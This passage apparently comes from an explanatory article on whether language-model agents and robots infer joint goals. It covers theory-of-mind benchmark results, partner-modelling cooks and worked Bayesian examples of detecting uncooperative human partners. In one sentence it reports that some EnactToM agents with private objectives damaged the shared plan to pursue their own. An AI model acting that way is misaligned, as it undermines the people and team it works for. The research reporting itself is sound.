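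The researchers checked that agents could complete every task when given all the private information. They then scored whether agents completed the tasks without it, and whether they correctly answered questions about what the others knew. A program wrote the hard tasks using examples, 90% of which earlier models had failed. The table gives success rates per attempt for the four models with complete results.

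| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| O3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that none of the seven models they tested completed any hard task in all three attempts, even though the models averaged 45% on the belief questions. This result adds little to the low average completion rates, because a model that succeeds 7% of the time will rarely succeed three times in a row. Gemini-Pro completed 20% of the hard tasks at least once but never completed the same one twice, so its successes look like luck. On the standard tasks, however, both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly.

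The researchers examined 40 failures by hand and found that the agents had mishandled information in 37 of them. Some told a partner where an object belonged only after the partner had put it somewhere else. Others used their few messages on an agent they couldn't reach, or repeatedly asked a partner to work in a room it couldn't enter. An Imagined We agent would also need to communicate well, because it can't include private information in its model of "we" until somebody shares it.

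EnactToM's instructions state the shared task, so it doesn't test whether agents infer a joint goal. Half of the tasks also give agents private objectives. In some of these, an agent damaged the shared plan to pursue its own objective, so stating the joint goal did not ensure that agents kept to it. The results are from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

### Do language-model agents form joint goals?

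Among the recent systems, a construction robot comes closest to inferring a joint goal. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot built a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each had a picture of how it should look from their own side, and the finished structure had to match both. For each picture the person might have, the robot used a language model to predict what the person would do, then compared the predictions with the person's actual moves.

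The robot can combine its inference about the person's picture with its own picture to work out what they should build. But it is still inferring an individual target, which the person had from the start. In a pilot study with five graduate students, teams needed fewer steps and students trusted the robot more when it made this inference than when it made none or followed a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Five people are too few to show how well this would work more generally.

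*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) compares ways for two language-model agents to coordinate on a shared task. They can observe each other's state, share what they know about objects or predict each other's next action. Again, the agents are given the joint goal and don't have to infer it, and any prediction is about an individual agent.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) studied agents that had not been told they had partners. They worked on their own tasks with access to a store of notes, supposedly for their own convenience. All four models tested read a partner's intermediate result when it was in the store, and pairs succeeded jointly only by using the store. The researchers note that this doesn't show that the agents meant to coordinate. An agent that doesn't know it has a partner can hardly share a goal with one, so the experiment shows why we shouldn't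 infer shared intention from joint success.

None of the studies above ran a direct test. Such a test would offer two agents several equally good goals and leave them to settle on one. It would then interrupt them, or offer one agent something better, and record whether they returned to the joint goal.

### When the partner does not share the "we"

An agent that infers joint goals may wrongly assume that its partner shares its goal, a mistake that a more cautious agent would avoid. For example, a kitchen robot might start out 90% confident that Ben is helping it make soup when he is not.

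Ben is making himself a sandwich and doesn't care about the soup. If he walks to a window beside the onions, a robot that considers only soup-making sub-tasks may conclude that he is fetching the onions. Under Lim and colleagues' rule, the robot then leaves the onions to Ben because he is closer, and nobody fetches them.

Ben might chop a tomato for either the soup or a sandwich, so watching him do it doesn't show whether he is a teammate. The robot learns more by taking over the job he was heading for. Suppose a teammate would then turn to another part of the soup with probability 0.8, while someone making a sandwich would do so with probability 0.1. If Ben carries on as before, the probability that he is a teammate falls from 0.9 to about 0.67. If he does so a second time, it falls to about 0.31.

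The robot can change its plan before it is certain what Ben will do. If leaving the onions to Ben saves the robot 10 steps when he fetches them and adds 30 when he doesn't, it should leave them only if the probability that he will fetch them is above 0.75.

**Ben is exploiting the robot.** He wants the soup but wants the robot to do the work. Unlike an indifferent person, he pays attention to the robot and may respond to it skilfully. A robot following Lim and colleagues' rule would do the washing-up as long as Ben stayed farther from the sink than it was. The meal might still go well, so a good meal is weak evidence that he is cooperating.

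The best evidence of whether Ben is a willing teammate or an exploiter comes from jobs where his interests and the team's differ. Suppose the pot needs scrubbing and Ben could do it sooner than the robot. A willing teammate scrubs it with probability 0.8 and an exploiter with probability 0.2. If Ben leaves it twice, the robot's probability that he is willing should fall from 0.9 to 0.36. Tasting the soup is not evidence for either, because both types would be glad to do it. The robot should also be careful about generalising from small favours, since an exploiter may do these to earn its trust.

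A robot can conclude that its partner is exploiting it only if it has considered exploitation as a possibility. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that starts by listing three to five intentions its partner might have, including ones opposed to its own goal, and updates their probabilities during a conversation. These are individual intentions, but a robot that infers a joint goal could use the same method to check whether it and its partner share a goal at all.

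**Ben was helping with the soup but has quietly changed goals.** His past behaviour is now misleading because it fits the soup goal. The evidence of a change is a run of actions that are improbable under that goal, which had explained his behaviour until then. Suppose each of his last three steps had probability 0.2 if he was still making soup and 0.8 if he had a new goal. If the chance that he had just changed goals was 5% before those steps, it rises to 46% after two of them and 77% after three.

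In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) built a cook that detects this kind of surprise. It assigns a probability to each job its partner might be doing. Before each update, it checks how probable the partner's latest actions were under its previous best guess. If they were very improbable and the cook had held that guess steadily and with high confidence, it stops its current task and prompts a language model for a new plan.

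In an open kitchen, this cook identified its partner's job correctly 79% of the time, compared with 78% for ProAgent, an earlier language-model cook. But even when it had identified the job correctly, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable job of its own 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new cook. Knowing when to abandon a plan therefore mattered more than guessing the partner's job better. In one setting, the new cook interrupted itself about twice a game, while with simpler rules it replanned between 43 and 169 times and scored about the same. Agents trained by reinforcement learning still scored higher in most settings, and all the partners were simulated.

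The robot cook infers which job Ben is doing but assumes that they both still want the same meal. It can therefore respond well if he switches from chopping to washing plates. But if he has given up on the soup, the robot will still look for a job that complements what he is doing, even though his work no longer contributes to the soup. It could detect the change from actions that fit no part of the recipe, but asking him may be easier. In Levesque and his colleagues' account of joint intention, a teammate who drops the goal should say so, but the robot can't count on Ben to do this.

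### Limits outside small games

A robot in a real kitchen would face many more possible goals than soup or a sandwich. Goel and colleagues wrote their list of jobs by hand, and Ni and colleagues defined their high-level actions in advance. Language models could help by proposing goals that nobody had listed. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends combining language models with an explicit record of a partner's goals, intentions and commitments, including the evidence for each and how uncertain each one is. People could then inspect the record for inconsistencies, but they would still have to check the model's proposals.

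Joint planning is also hard to compute, and private information makes it harder. Mangalindan and colleagues discuss a method that resembles the imagined controller, in which a fictitious coordinator uses only information that everybody shares. The right move may depend on a picture that only the person has seen, so the coordinator can't just tell them to place the red piece. It has to choose a rule that gives a move for every possible picture. With 5 possible pictures and 20 possible moves, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million rules for a single turn. The researchers consider a direct solution impractical, so their robot relies on a language model's approximate predictions and a separate program that rejects physically impossible moves.

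Even with a complete list of goals and enough computing power, a robot needs a reasonable model of how people act. Goel and colleagues' cook estimates what its partner would do by working out what it would do in the same job. Ni and colleagues trained their networks on the assumption that partners never change their minds partway through a high-level action or carry one out by accident. A person who walks to the fridge, forgets why and comes back fits neither model. A robot that cannot explain this behavior may infer a new goal and abandon a plan that the person still expects to follow.
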